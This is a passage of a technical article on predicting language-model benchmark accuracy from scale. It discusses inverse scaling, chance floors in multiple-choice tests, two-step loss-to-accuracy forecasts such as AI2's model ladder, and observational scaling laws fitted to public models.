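*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. One winner, NeQA, inserts "not" into existing questions. For example, it asks what a beagle is not a type of and gives the options "dog" and "pigeon". Small models scored close to 50%, but many model families fell below that beyond about 10²² training operations.

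The usual explanation is that such a task contains an easier one, here the question without the "not". A small model can do neither task, so it scores near chance. A medium-sized model does the easier task and so gets the intended one systematically wrong. A large enough model does the intended task. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this prediction on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, fell overall on four, and rose throughout on one. The table gives PaLM's accuracy in percent on five of the tasks, each with two options.

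| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |

In Hindsight Neglect, the model must say whether someone was right to take a bet. In the ten worked examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the question itself, a bad bet happens to win, so a model that has learned to judge by results gets it wrong. The largest PaLM model's accuracy recovered fully on this task. It still scored below chance and below the smallest model on NeQA and on Memo Trap, where the prompt requests a famous phrase with a different ending. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect and Into the Unknown but also scored below chance on Memo Trap.

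Scores on Modus Tollens are extreme because "Yes" is the right answer to every question. A model that tends to answer "Yes" to this kind of prompt can score 100%, and one that tends to answer "No" can score 0%, whether or not it can follow the logic.

These dips also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example with its reasoning, PaLM's scores on NeQA became 53.7%, 52.7%, 69.3% and 89.0%.

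Inverse scaling is harder to demonstrate on ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by 66.1% to 41.5% on average. But the study selected these problems because small models did better on them, so some gap was certain, and luck will have contributed to it. The share of such problems was highest, at 11.3%, on BoolQ, which has only two options, making lucky answers especially common.

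### What a dip does to a fitted curve

Suppose, as in Samejima's model of exam questions, that a model solves a share s of the questions, falls for a tempting wrong option on a share d, and guesses on the rest. Rescaling its accuracy, s + (1 − s − d)/k, gives

r = s − d/(k − 1).

A negative r therefore means that the model loses more accuracy to misleading wrong options than it gains from what it knows, compared with guessing. The lowest possible value is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 with two options and −1/3 with four. Accuracy alone cannot separate s from d. On a four-option test, a model that solves 15% of the questions, is misled by wrong options on 45% and guesses on 40% scores exactly 25%. If its successor solves the same 15% but guesses on all the rest, it scores 36%.

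For Hindsight Neglect, the rescaled accuracies are −0.07, −0.60, −0.10 and 0.77. The first three are negative, so the floor-adjusted logit is undefined for all but the largest model. Fitting a sigmoid with a 50% floor to the raw scores of the three smaller models avoids the logit, but the best fit is a flat line at 50%. A sigmoid without a floor can be fitted to the same three scores, but it slopes slightly downwards and forecasts 34% for the largest model, which scored 88.3%. Subtracting a smaller constant does not help, because a sigmoid cannot fall and then rise as the scores do.

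### The 14% correction

Lowering the floor below every score at least makes all the logits defined. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tried this on MMLU. The post examines whether tasks that improve quickly from one model to the next keep doing so. For each BIG-bench task and MMLU subject, it compares the gain from a small Gopher model to the 7-billion-parameter one with the gain from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters. The correlation was about zero. For PaLM on BIG-bench, the earlier gain accounted for only 4% of the variation in the later one.

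After readers suggested using logits instead of percentages, the author recalculated the Gopher correlations. For MMLU, they first subtracted 14%, the lowest score of any model on any task, rather than the 25% chance level. The correlation was still zero.

Subtracting 25% would have left many subjects without a logit, but 14% is roughly the lowest score to expect from guessing across this many tests, not a measurement of the floor. Many MMLU subjects have around 100 questions, so a guesser's score has a standard error of 4.3 points. If three models guessed on all 57 subjects, roughly one of their 171 scores would be 14% or lower. With 14% as the floor, a pure guesser has a rescaled accuracy of 0.13, as if it could answer an eighth of the questions without guessing.

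Some readers blamed noise for the missing correlation, since the smaller models score close to chance on MMLU. The author replied that noise should make the correlation negative. If the middle model is lucky on a subject, the gain from the smallest model to the middle one looks too large, and the gain from the middle model to the largest looks too small. For three models that all guess, the expected correlation is −0.5, and the post reports a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models. The author also found a highly significant difference between the models with 400 million and 7 billion parameters, so their scores are not pure noise.

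However, the negative correlation is much weaker when the largest model scores above the floor. If the two smaller models guess, each subject has 100 questions, and the largest model's true gains have a standard deviation of 15 points across subjects, the expected correlation is −0.19. With 57 subjects, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.13, so a result near zero would not be surprising.

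Even without noise, one gain is a poor guide to the next when tasks rise above the floor at different model sizes. If five tasks follow the constructed four-option curve, but each is shifted from the last by a factor of ten in model size, they can be compared at three sizes, each ten times the previous one. The two successive gains on each task, in percentage points, are then 1.2 and 7.6, 7.6 and 28.6, 28.6 and 28.6, 28.6 and 7.6, and 7.6 and 1.2. The first gain accounts for only 8% of the variation in the second, although every curve is regular. The post therefore shows that recent gains are a bad forecasting rule, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in its title.

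### Changing the number of options

If the floor comes from guessing, it should fall when a test offers more options. On ArchitectureIQ, the know-or-guess formula fitted this pattern with an R² of at least 0.94, helped by the trivial point at k = 1. To judge this R², suppose instead that a model never knows an answer for certain but finds the right option four times as attractive as each wrong one, and chooses in proportion. Its accuracy is 4/(k + 3), which is 80%, 67%, 50% and 31% for 2, 3, 5 and 10 options. This approaches zero as options are added, whereas the know-or-guess formula levels off at s. Fitted to these invented accuracies, the know-or-guess formula reaches an R² of 0.87 with the trivial point and 0.73 without it. The trivial point therefore raises R² considerably, but 0.94 is still higher than this kind of choosing would produce. For weak models, a high R² is little evidence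 that the formula is right, because if the right option is only twice as attractive, the formula reaches 0.96 even though it is wrong.

ArchitectureIQ is also a favourable case for the formula, because its wrong options are randomly drawn recipes that were not written to mislead. Ren and colleagues kept a question only if the correct recipe's worst result in ten training runs beat the best result of every wrong one.

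MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has up to ten options per question, which lowers the chance level from 25% to about 10%. With ten options, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses on the rest would score 46% instead of 55%, so a nine-point drop need not mean the questions are harder. But MMLU-Pro's makers also removed easy questions and added difficult ones. Unlike Ren and colleagues' experiment, a comparison of the two benchmarks therefore cannot isolate the effect of the extra options.

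More options do reduce the noise. At the floor, the standard error of rescaled accuracy on n questions is

1/√((k − 1)n).

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a chance-corrected score under random guessing is 3.2 points for two options, 1.8 for four and 1.1 for ten. A ten-option test therefore needs only a third as many questions as a four-option test to detect the same small amount of knowledge.

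Ignoring the floor still causes large forecast errors when the floor is lower. If the constructed test had ten options instead of four, its accuracies at 10⁷, 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters would be 10.2%, 11.6% and 20.7%. A plain sigmoid fitted to their logits would forecast 35% at 10¹¹, where the true value would be 89%. The error would be 54 points, compared with 48 on the four-option version.

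## The AI2 model ladder: predicting accuracy through task loss

If accuracy is flat across all the models a developer can afford to train, the developer can extrapolate another measure and convert the result to accuracy. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with task loss. The researchers worked mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which trains the OLMo language models and publishes them in full. Their "ladder" is a set of small models with the same architecture and training text as two large OLMo 2 models, whose scores they wanted to predict.

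### From size to loss, and from loss to accuracy

The first step predicts task loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

This is the power law for loss with a second term for data. The formula treats N and D separately because two models trained with the same compute can reach different losses if one is smaller and trained on more text. To measure the task loss, Bhagia and colleagues give the model a question without its options, take the negative log-probability of the correct answer's text, and divide by the length of that text in bytes, so the wrong options don't affect the loss.

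The second step converts task loss to accuracy:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−g(L − L₀))) + b.

Here g is the steepness and L₀ the midpoint of a floored sigmoid with task loss on the horizontal axis. The fitted values of a are negative because accuracy falls as loss rises. At very low loss, the fraction approaches zero and accuracy approaches its ceiling, b. At very high loss, the fraction approaches a, so the accuracy floor is a + b.

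Bhagia and colleagues fit all four constants separately for each benchmark, so the floor is not fixed at 1/k. On MMLU the fitted floor is 0.26, close to the chance level of 0.25. On ARC Easy it is 0.35, where chance is about 0.25, and on CommonsenseQA it is 0.14, where chance is 0.20. On these last two tests, ranked-choice accuracy probably leaves the floor early, so few data points lie near it and the fitted floor depends mostly on the shape of the curve at higher accuracies. These two values should therefore not be read as the scores of models that know nothing.

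No small model, by contrast, comes near the upper end, so Bhagia and colleagues add one artificial data point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. The point is reasonable because a model with zero loss gives the correct answer with certainty. Adding it keeps the ceiling from drifting when the data are noisy.

### What task loss adds near chance

Task loss can improve while accuracy stays at chance, as it did for LaMDA on BIG-bench, and a trend in task loss can be much easier to distinguish from noise than a trend in accuracy.

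Suppose the models in the constructed four-option test have task losses of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 at 10⁷, 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters. Between the first two models, accuracy rises by about one percentage point, which is less than the standard error on 1,000 questions. If the losses on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average loss over the same 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.016, and the drop in loss of 0.2 between those two models is more than twelve times as large.

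Extending the trend gives losses of 0.8 and 0.6 for the next two models. But the forecaster still has to convert a loss of 0.6 into an accuracy, using only the same three accuracies as before. The loss in this example is linear in log₁₀ N, so fitting accuracy to loss is exactly as hard as fitting accuracy to size, with the same sensitivity to noise and to the assumed floor. Even a perfect loss forecast leaves out the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options, which also affect accuracy.

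Predicting accuracy through task loss mainly helps by letting the second step use more data. If accuracy depends only on task loss, then half-trained models, small models trained on unusually large amounts of text, and other developers' models all lie on one curve. Bhagia and colleagues saved checkpoints (snapshots of a model during training) from 16 training runs, which gave them about 1,400 points for the second step. They dropped the first 10% of each run and smoothed the rest over five checkpoints at a time. Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so these points provide much less information than 1,400 separate models would. A half-trained model is also usually worse than the finished one, so the forecaster needs stronger models to extend the curve beyond the best small model.

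### Sixteen small models and two large ones

The ladder's models have 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla work led to a common rule that about 20 training tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Bhagia and colleagues trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the number of tokens this rule gives. One target model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter model was therefore trained on about 28 times the Chinchilla amount, compared with at most 10 times for the ladder models.

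Training all 16 small models took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations. That is 3.2% of the compute used to train the smaller target model, 1.3% for the larger one, and just under 1% for the two combined. The table gives the predicted and actual accuracies in percent, all in the ranked-choice format.

| Test | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
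| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts are off by at most 2.1 points on the first four tests and by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The MMLU result is the most impressive, because the largest ladder model scored only around 35% on it and the forecast of the remaining rise, about 14 points, was almost exact.

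A missing or misplaced floor does not explain most of the failure on ARC Easy. The first step overestimated the loss by 13% for the smaller target and 16% for the larger. When Bhagia and colleagues put the true loss into the second step, the predicted accuracy was off by 4.5% and 6.0% of the actual value, compared with 9.4% and 11.4% for the full forecast. On ARC Challenge, both steps had sizeable errors, which pushed the forecast in the same direction.

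A single accurate forecast of a score is weak evidence that both steps work, because their errors can cancel. On Social IQa, the first step overestimated the loss, which lowers the accuracy forecast, and the second step overestimated the accuracy at a given loss. The combined forecast was better than the second step alone for both targets. BoolQ is a more extreme case. Bhagia and colleagues left it out of the main results, together with WinoGrande, because scores did not rise steadily along the ladder. The full BoolQ forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model missed by 1.8% of the actual accuracy, even though the loss forecast missed by 11.4%.

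Bhagia and colleagues suggest that developers can judge beforehand which forecasts to trust by looking at how much the task loss of the largest ladder model fluctuates over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tests, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step for the smaller target. But WinoGrande has by far the largest value of both, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.33, which could easily be chance with only nine tests.

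Cutting the small models' total compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the smaller target model's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training small ones for longer.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried other routes from size to accuracy. Since accuracy depends on the wrong options, one might expect a loss that includes them to do better. On MMLU it did much worse, with relative errors of 18% and 20%. The first step extrapolated this loss less well, and accuracy was much more sensitive to errors in it. A single formula from N and D straight to accuracy gave errors of 5.6% and 7.1% on MMLU but did better than the two-step method on HellaSwag and PIQA. (In later experiments by Krajewski and colleagues, direct fits to compute beat two-step fits.)

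Forecasts through ordinary loss on C4, a collection of web pages, were more accurate on average than forecasts through task loss. Across the eight tests, their mean relative errors for the two targets were 3.0% and 5.4%, compared with 5.9% and 6.1% through task loss. Bhagia and colleagues kept task loss because it was better on MMLU, the test they cared about most. That priority is sensible, but they could see the targets' real scores when they made the comparison, so the MMLU errors of 1.3% and 0.7% are probably somewhat lower than a developer should expect from a forecast made in advance.

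### Three phases in the letter format

All of these forecasts are for ranked-choice accuracy. In the letter format, models usually need several billion parameters to score above chance, so a ladder that ends at 1.3 billion provides no above-chance scores to fit. Bhagia and colleagues describe three phases, in which accuracy is random at first, then rises fast, and then grows steadily. As with other chance-level data, fitting a sigmoid to the first phase would not reliably locate the start of the rise, and the second phase is too short and steep to help much.

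They therefore fitted only the third phase, and got relative errors of 3.0% and 1.0%. These forecasts are good, but they require data from checkpoints of the target model itself, because the small models never reach the third phase. They become possible only after 25–50% of the target's training, which for the 7-billion-parameter model takes 8 to 15 times as much compute as the whole ladder. A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether to finish a run, but not whether to start one. The forecast also cannot predict when letter-format accuracy will rise above the floor, because by then it already has.

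### Llama 3 and the Densing Law

Stronger models from elsewhere can provide data for the upper part of the curve fitted in the second step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this before the AI2 ladder to forecast the ARC Challenge score of its largest model, which had 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations. For the first step, Meta fitted a linear relation between task loss and compute to small models trained with up to 10²² operations. For the second, it fitted a sigmoid to the same small models plus the finished Llama 2 models from the previous generation.

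The forecast slightly underestimated the final score, although the largest model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. The AI2 ladder missed by 10 to 11 points on the same benchmark, over compute gaps of only about 80 and 200 times. Meta's use of Llama 2 models probably explains part of the difference, even though those models had a different tokenizer and different training text. The accuracy ceiling may also explain some of it. If the forecast was for the letter format, in which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scores above 90%, the largest model was close to the top of the sigmoid, where even a large error in loss barely changes accuracy. Meta's report shows the forecast for only this benchmark.

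Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, ran into the floor directly. They wanted to express a model's quality as a density: the number of parameters that a reference family would need to match the model's score, divided by the number it actually has. That requires a curve from size to score for the reference family. They trained six sizes of small model, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and found that most scored no better than random guessing. The small models were still useful for the first step, because their losses followed a power law in N and D. For the second step, Xiao and colleagues added well-trained public models from the MiniCPM-3 series, and fitted

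score = c/(1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d,

where d is the lower limit and, like the AI2 floor, free to take any value.

They computed the loss on multiple-choice questions differently from AI2. They put all the options in the prompt and measured the loss on an analysis of the question, written by GPT-4o, followed by the answer letter. They reasoned that the loss on the correct option's text alone doesn't account for the wrong options, and that the loss on a single letter is too unstable.

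As a check, Xiao and colleagues fitted the second step to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and held back two models with tens of billions. The curve predicted the two large models' scores well, but it used their actual losses rather than predicted ones, so the check covers only the second step.

To calculate a density, Xiao and colleagues invert the curve, going from score to loss to size. The inversion uses the term ln(c/(score − d) − 1), which has the same problem as the floor-adjusted logit: it is undefined for scores at or below d and magnifies noise in scores just above it. The method therefore requires benchmarks on which the model scores clearly above chance, and Xiao and colleagues left out most public models older than Llama 1 because their scores were not meaningful.

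### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie and colleagues got their 39% figure from 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024 to argue that language models scale reliably. Only 18 of the tasks improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups: tasks where better models scored lower, tasks where scores went up and down, noisy tasks, tasks with no trend, and "breakthrough" tasks where scores stay flat and then jump.

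They counted a task as predictable if accuracy was close to a straight line in a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. A sigmoid with a floor would fail this test if the data covered both the floor and the rise, and the task would count as a breakthrough. The 28 failures therefore include some tasks that the second step of the AI2 method could in principle describe, though not necessarily forecast from the flat part.

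Lourie and colleagues also used general validation loss, which depends on the choice of validation text. On HellaSwag, models trained on the C4 and RedPajama text collections fall on one curve if the loss is measured on C4. If it is measured on computer code, the C4 models appear much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching the validation text reverses which training collection looks better. Task loss avoids this choice because it is measured on the benchmark's own text.

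Changes in the test itself are harder to avoid. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre and colleagues' data and DataDecide, and show three whose trends differ. Scores on CommonsenseQA rise and fall in Gadre and colleagues' data but follow a clean curve in DataDecide. The two versions have different numbers of answer options and therefore different chance levels, but that alone wouldn't make scores rise and fall. BoolQ shows no trend in DataDecide because the models there cover too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appears over the wider range in Gadre and colleagues' data. At least some tasks that seem to have no trend may therefore follow an ordinary curve over a wider range of losses.

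In 2026 the count drew several responses, two of them with Lourie as a co-author. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, accept that no simple formula suits every task, and train a small neural network to make the forecasts. They compare it with the same four-constant sigmoid that AI2 used, fitted to general validation loss. They give the sigmoid the true future loss, so all of its error comes from converting loss to accuracy. Across 66 tasks, the average error is 3.56 points for the sigmoid and 1.99 for the network. On MMLU the sigmoid's error is 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 points from always predicting the average accuracy of the training data.

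This comparison is a harder test of the sigmoid than AI2's own, because Hu and colleagues fit one curve per task to models trained on 24 different text mixtures, while the ladder and its targets share a single mixture. The network also takes as input the accuracies from the first 20% of each run it forecasts, so, like AI2's letter-format method, it cannot make a forecast before training starts. Its MMLU forecasts seem to depend mostly on those early accuracies, since a version of the network without the loss as input has an error of 2.1 points, against 2.0 for the full version.

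Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also predict accuracy through an intermediate quantity, but use a different one from loss. They run a model on a solution written by a stronger model or a human expert and measure how well it predicts each token, for instance whether the token is among the five it rates most likely. They average these measurements, giving more weight to some tokens, such as rare ones. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps when given the start of the solution, so these averages can separate models whose accuracies look the same. When used to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute, they gave about half the error of forecasts from loss or compute.

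Lourie's follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments*, repeats the 39% but makes a more hopeful case for loss. It relies on earlier findings that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same pretraining loss, even if nobody can say in advance what those abilities will be. Loss is then enough for someone who only wants to know which of two designs is better. The paper attributes much of the trouble with small models to poor tuning of settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law in the loss, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Better tuning should make the first step of a two-step forecast more reliable, but it doesn't show where accuracy rises above the floor.

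Van Adrichem and colleagues go after the floor itself, by making the test easier until small models can score on it. They show the model part of a worked solution, either the beginning or the whole text with some of the words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens. The share of the solution on show, or the strength of the influence, is the hint level H. They then fit a single curve to all models at all hint levels:

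accuracy = max(F, ℓ + (u − ℓ)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where C is the logarithm of compute or model size, ℓ and u are the limits of the sigmoid, and F is a separate floor below which accuracy cannot fall. Setting H = 0 gives the forecast for the original test.

Hints work here because they act much like extra scale. In one family of models, accuracy on GSM8K stayed near zero up to 10²² training operations, but when half the words of the solution were shown, every model with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. When the stronger model helped choose the tokens, a curve fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ operations came within 3 points of the 25.9% scored by a model with 10²³. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to 10²² operations. Across several families and three tests, hints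 cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

These tests are GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard expert questions), and the small models start close to zero on all of them. On a four-option test, a model would start near 25% at every hint level, and hints that rule out wrong options could raise its score without any gain in knowledge. The formula can represent such a floor with F, but a forecaster would have to choose hints that don't change the guessing rate.

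## Observational scaling laws: fitting curves to many public models

Meta and Xiao et al. filled in the upper part of their curves with finished models from elsewhere. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) trained no models for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used about 100 public models, including 77 base models (models without chat training) from 21 families.

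A single model family usually has only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable fit. Pooling families provides more points, but compute is then a poor horizontal axis, because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. The largest BLOOM model used nearly ten times as much compute as the smallest Llama model, but it scored 31% on MMLU, while the Llama model scored 36%. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a measure of capability calculated from other benchmark scores.

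### From benchmark scores to equivalent compute

The inputs are each base model's scores on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, XWinograd (a multilingual relative of WinoGrande) and HumanEval (a programming test). Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of these scores that varies most across models, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation and gives positive weight to all eight tests, with the most on GSM8K (0.55) and MMLU (0.45). The first three components together account for about 97% and form a model's capability vector S.

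The next step fits the error rate E on a new task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

E = h·σ(β·S + α).

Here β holds one weight per component, α is a constant, and h is a number between 0.8 and 1.

The quantity P = β·S + α is hard to interpret, so the last step converts it into compute. Within one family, P is close to a straight line in the logarithm of compute, P = w·log C + b. Ruan and colleagues fit this line to Llama 2 and solve it for C, which gives the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match the model in question:

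log C = (P − b)/w.

For Word Unscramble, a BIG-bench task, they publish the fitted weights. With accuracy in place of error, the formula is

accuracy = σ(2.00x − 6.11),

where x is the base-10 logarithm of Llama 2-equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ operations. Applying the weights to the scores of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and taking its GSM8K score as zero, gives −3.8 for the expression in brackets. The predicted accuracy is therefore about 2%, and x is about 1.16, or 1.4 × 10²² operations. Pythia's training actually took 2.2 × 10²². Llama 2 has only three sizes, and the smallest used 8.4 × 10²², so the conversion extends a line through three points well below its range.

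### What h does

Since σ never exceeds 1, the error never exceeds h. Using 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), with z = β·S + α, the same formula for accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − h·σ(z) = (1 − h) + h·σ(−z).

This is the floored sigmoid with a floor of 1 − h. Fitting raw accuracy would need h = 0.75 on a four-option test and h = 0.5 on a two-option test, but the constraint h ≥ 0.8 limits the floor to 20% and rules out both.

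The method therefore depends on correcting the target scores for chance before the fit. For BIG-Bench Hard, Ruan and colleagues normalise each task's accuracy by its random-guessing accuracy. Their plotted scores on GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, start close to zero, as corrected scores would. After such a correction the floor should be 0, and in most of their fits h was indeed 1. It was 0.99 and 0.97 in the fits for two collections of agent tasks, which have no answer options to guess from.

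The eight input scores are raw, not corrected for chance. Subtracting a chance level from each would not affect the results, because principal component analysis already subtracts each test's average. But dividing by 1 − 1/k would double the spread of WinoGrande scores and so increase that test's weight.

When a model guesses on a test, its score gives no information about the model, even after correction for chance. The Pythia models all score between 24% and 27% on MMLU. Their HellaSwag scores rise with size from 27% to 70%, so the capability measure can distinguish these models even though MMLU cannot.

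The floor probably also affects how efficient each family appears. The first component rises by 0.52 per tenfold increase in compute for Llama 2 and by 0.17 for Pythia, and Ruan and colleagues interpret such slopes as efficiency in turning compute into capability. But MMLU contributes about 0.12 to Llama 2's slope and almost nothing to Pythia's, because every Pythia model scores at chance on it. Replacing MMLU with a test suited to weak models would remove some of the difference.

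### Forecasts on tasks called emergent

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. For Word Unscramble and Persian question answering, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and used it to forecast the performance of the other 30. For two arithmetic tasks, many models under that limit already scored almost perfectly, so they cut the limit to a quarter of that compute and removed GSM8K from the inputs.

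The table gives the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, of forecasts made from compute or from one to four components.

| Task | Compute | 1 component | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Unscramble | 11 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Persian question answering | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 60 | 13 | 22 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 23 | 11 | 18 |

Three components gave lower errors than compute on every task, and model size gave higher errors than compute. However, the result for subtraction depends heavily on the number of components, and Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because that number worked best in most of their experiments. The errors in the three-component column are therefore likely to be somewhat too low.

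In a fairer test, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. With these models included, the errors were 6, 6, 11 and 10 points, compared with 11, 14, 25 and 35 for predictions from compute. The method's errors were also smaller on three harder tests: 3 points against 5 on GPQA, 5 against 11 on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and 4 against 16 on BIG-Bench Hard.

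Predicting a model's score on Persian question answering requires its scores on the other benchmarks, not just its training compute, so someone must already have trained the model. A developer planning a larger model would first have to estimate its capability by extrapolating the model family's trend of capability against compute. That trend is usually close to a straight line (R² above 0.9), but the line is often fitted to a handful of models.

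The target task also needs some scores above the floor. Ruan and colleagues say they can often forecast the transition from near-random to high performance using models that score only slightly above random, but their confidence intervals widen when few models score above random, as on Persian question answering. They left two tests out of the harder set because open models had barely started to score on them, and they raised the compute limit for GPQA and MATH to include more models with non-trivial scores.

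### The best score for a given amount of compute

Public models differ for another reason: what developers do after the main training run. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer can expect to reach with a given training budget and good later training. They combine about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 of their own and fit a curve near the top of the scores instead of through the middle:

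q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz), with β ≥ 0,

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's training compute. The curve should have 98% of models below it. To achieve this, the fit charges 0.98 per point of accuracy for a model above the curve and 0.02 for one below. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 for every model above it and costs 0.02 for every model below, so the two balance when 2% of models are above.

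Using the maximum instead could let a single odd result determine the value. One model derived from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best with the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues do not try to establish why, but they mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possible causes of such spikes.

The lower limit y₀ can take any value from 0 to 1, and the ceiling y₀ + L can be anything up to 1. Fixing y₀ at 1/k would be wrong here even if every weak model guessed. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, 98% of guessers score below about 27.8%, so the curve for the top 2% should start there rather than at 25%. A free lower limit can account for this difference.

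To see whether the curves are stable over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted a curve to the models in each period and tested it on those in the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning), the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This check wouldn't reveal a curve that was much too high, because the share can't exceed 100% and so would still be within 2 points of the target. The fitting loss, which does penalise a curve for being too high, was also stable on these benchmarks.

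Averaged over all six tests, the sigmoid missed the intended share by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The comparison used only the range of compute that both periods covered, so it shows that the curves hold for a few months but does not test whether they extrapolate to larger models.

The curve for MATH kept shifting over the period covered by the data. In a separate fit, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on the benchmark's hardest level rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A curve based on compute alone could not have forecast this rise, whatever floor it used.

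The same fit illustrates what happens when a model of scores leaves out the floor. It is linear in the ordinary logit, and on MMLU-Pro its estimate of the effect of model size grows from 0.00 to 0.47 while the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model rises from 15% to 52%. The scores appear to be raw accuracies, and chance is about 10%. Near a floor, an ordinary logit understates any effect by a factor of

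rescaled accuracy / raw accuracy,

which is 0.37 at a score of 15% and 0.90 at 52%. The estimated effect would thus grow about 2.4-fold even if size always mattered equally. That is a substantial distortion, although it cannot turn a zero into 0.47.

### Capability and measurement error

Principal component analysis treats all variation in scores as differences between models, but near the chance floor much of that variation is luck. Suppose a group of weak models is tested on 250 four-option questions, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each score has a standard error of 2.7 points, so only about 35% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between the models.

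The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the components in Ruan and colleagues' approach fit noise in the particular benchmarks used, because they account for as much variation as possible, and that the main component is largely a stand-in for model size. Zhang and colleagues' data give some support to the second point, since only the first of the three main components in their scores rises clearly with compute.

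Psychologists' latent factor models do allow for measurement error. They assume that a few unobserved abilities produce the test scores, with some error added. But they don't include model size, so when researchers apply them to language models, the dominant factor is again mostly size. The thesis combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the abilities and the abilities determine the scores, with some error.

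On BIG-Bench Hard, this model fitted better than the latent factor models by measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. The comparison tested whether the abilities carry over to other tasks. To forecast a larger model, a developer also needs them to carry over to other model sizes, which it did not test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

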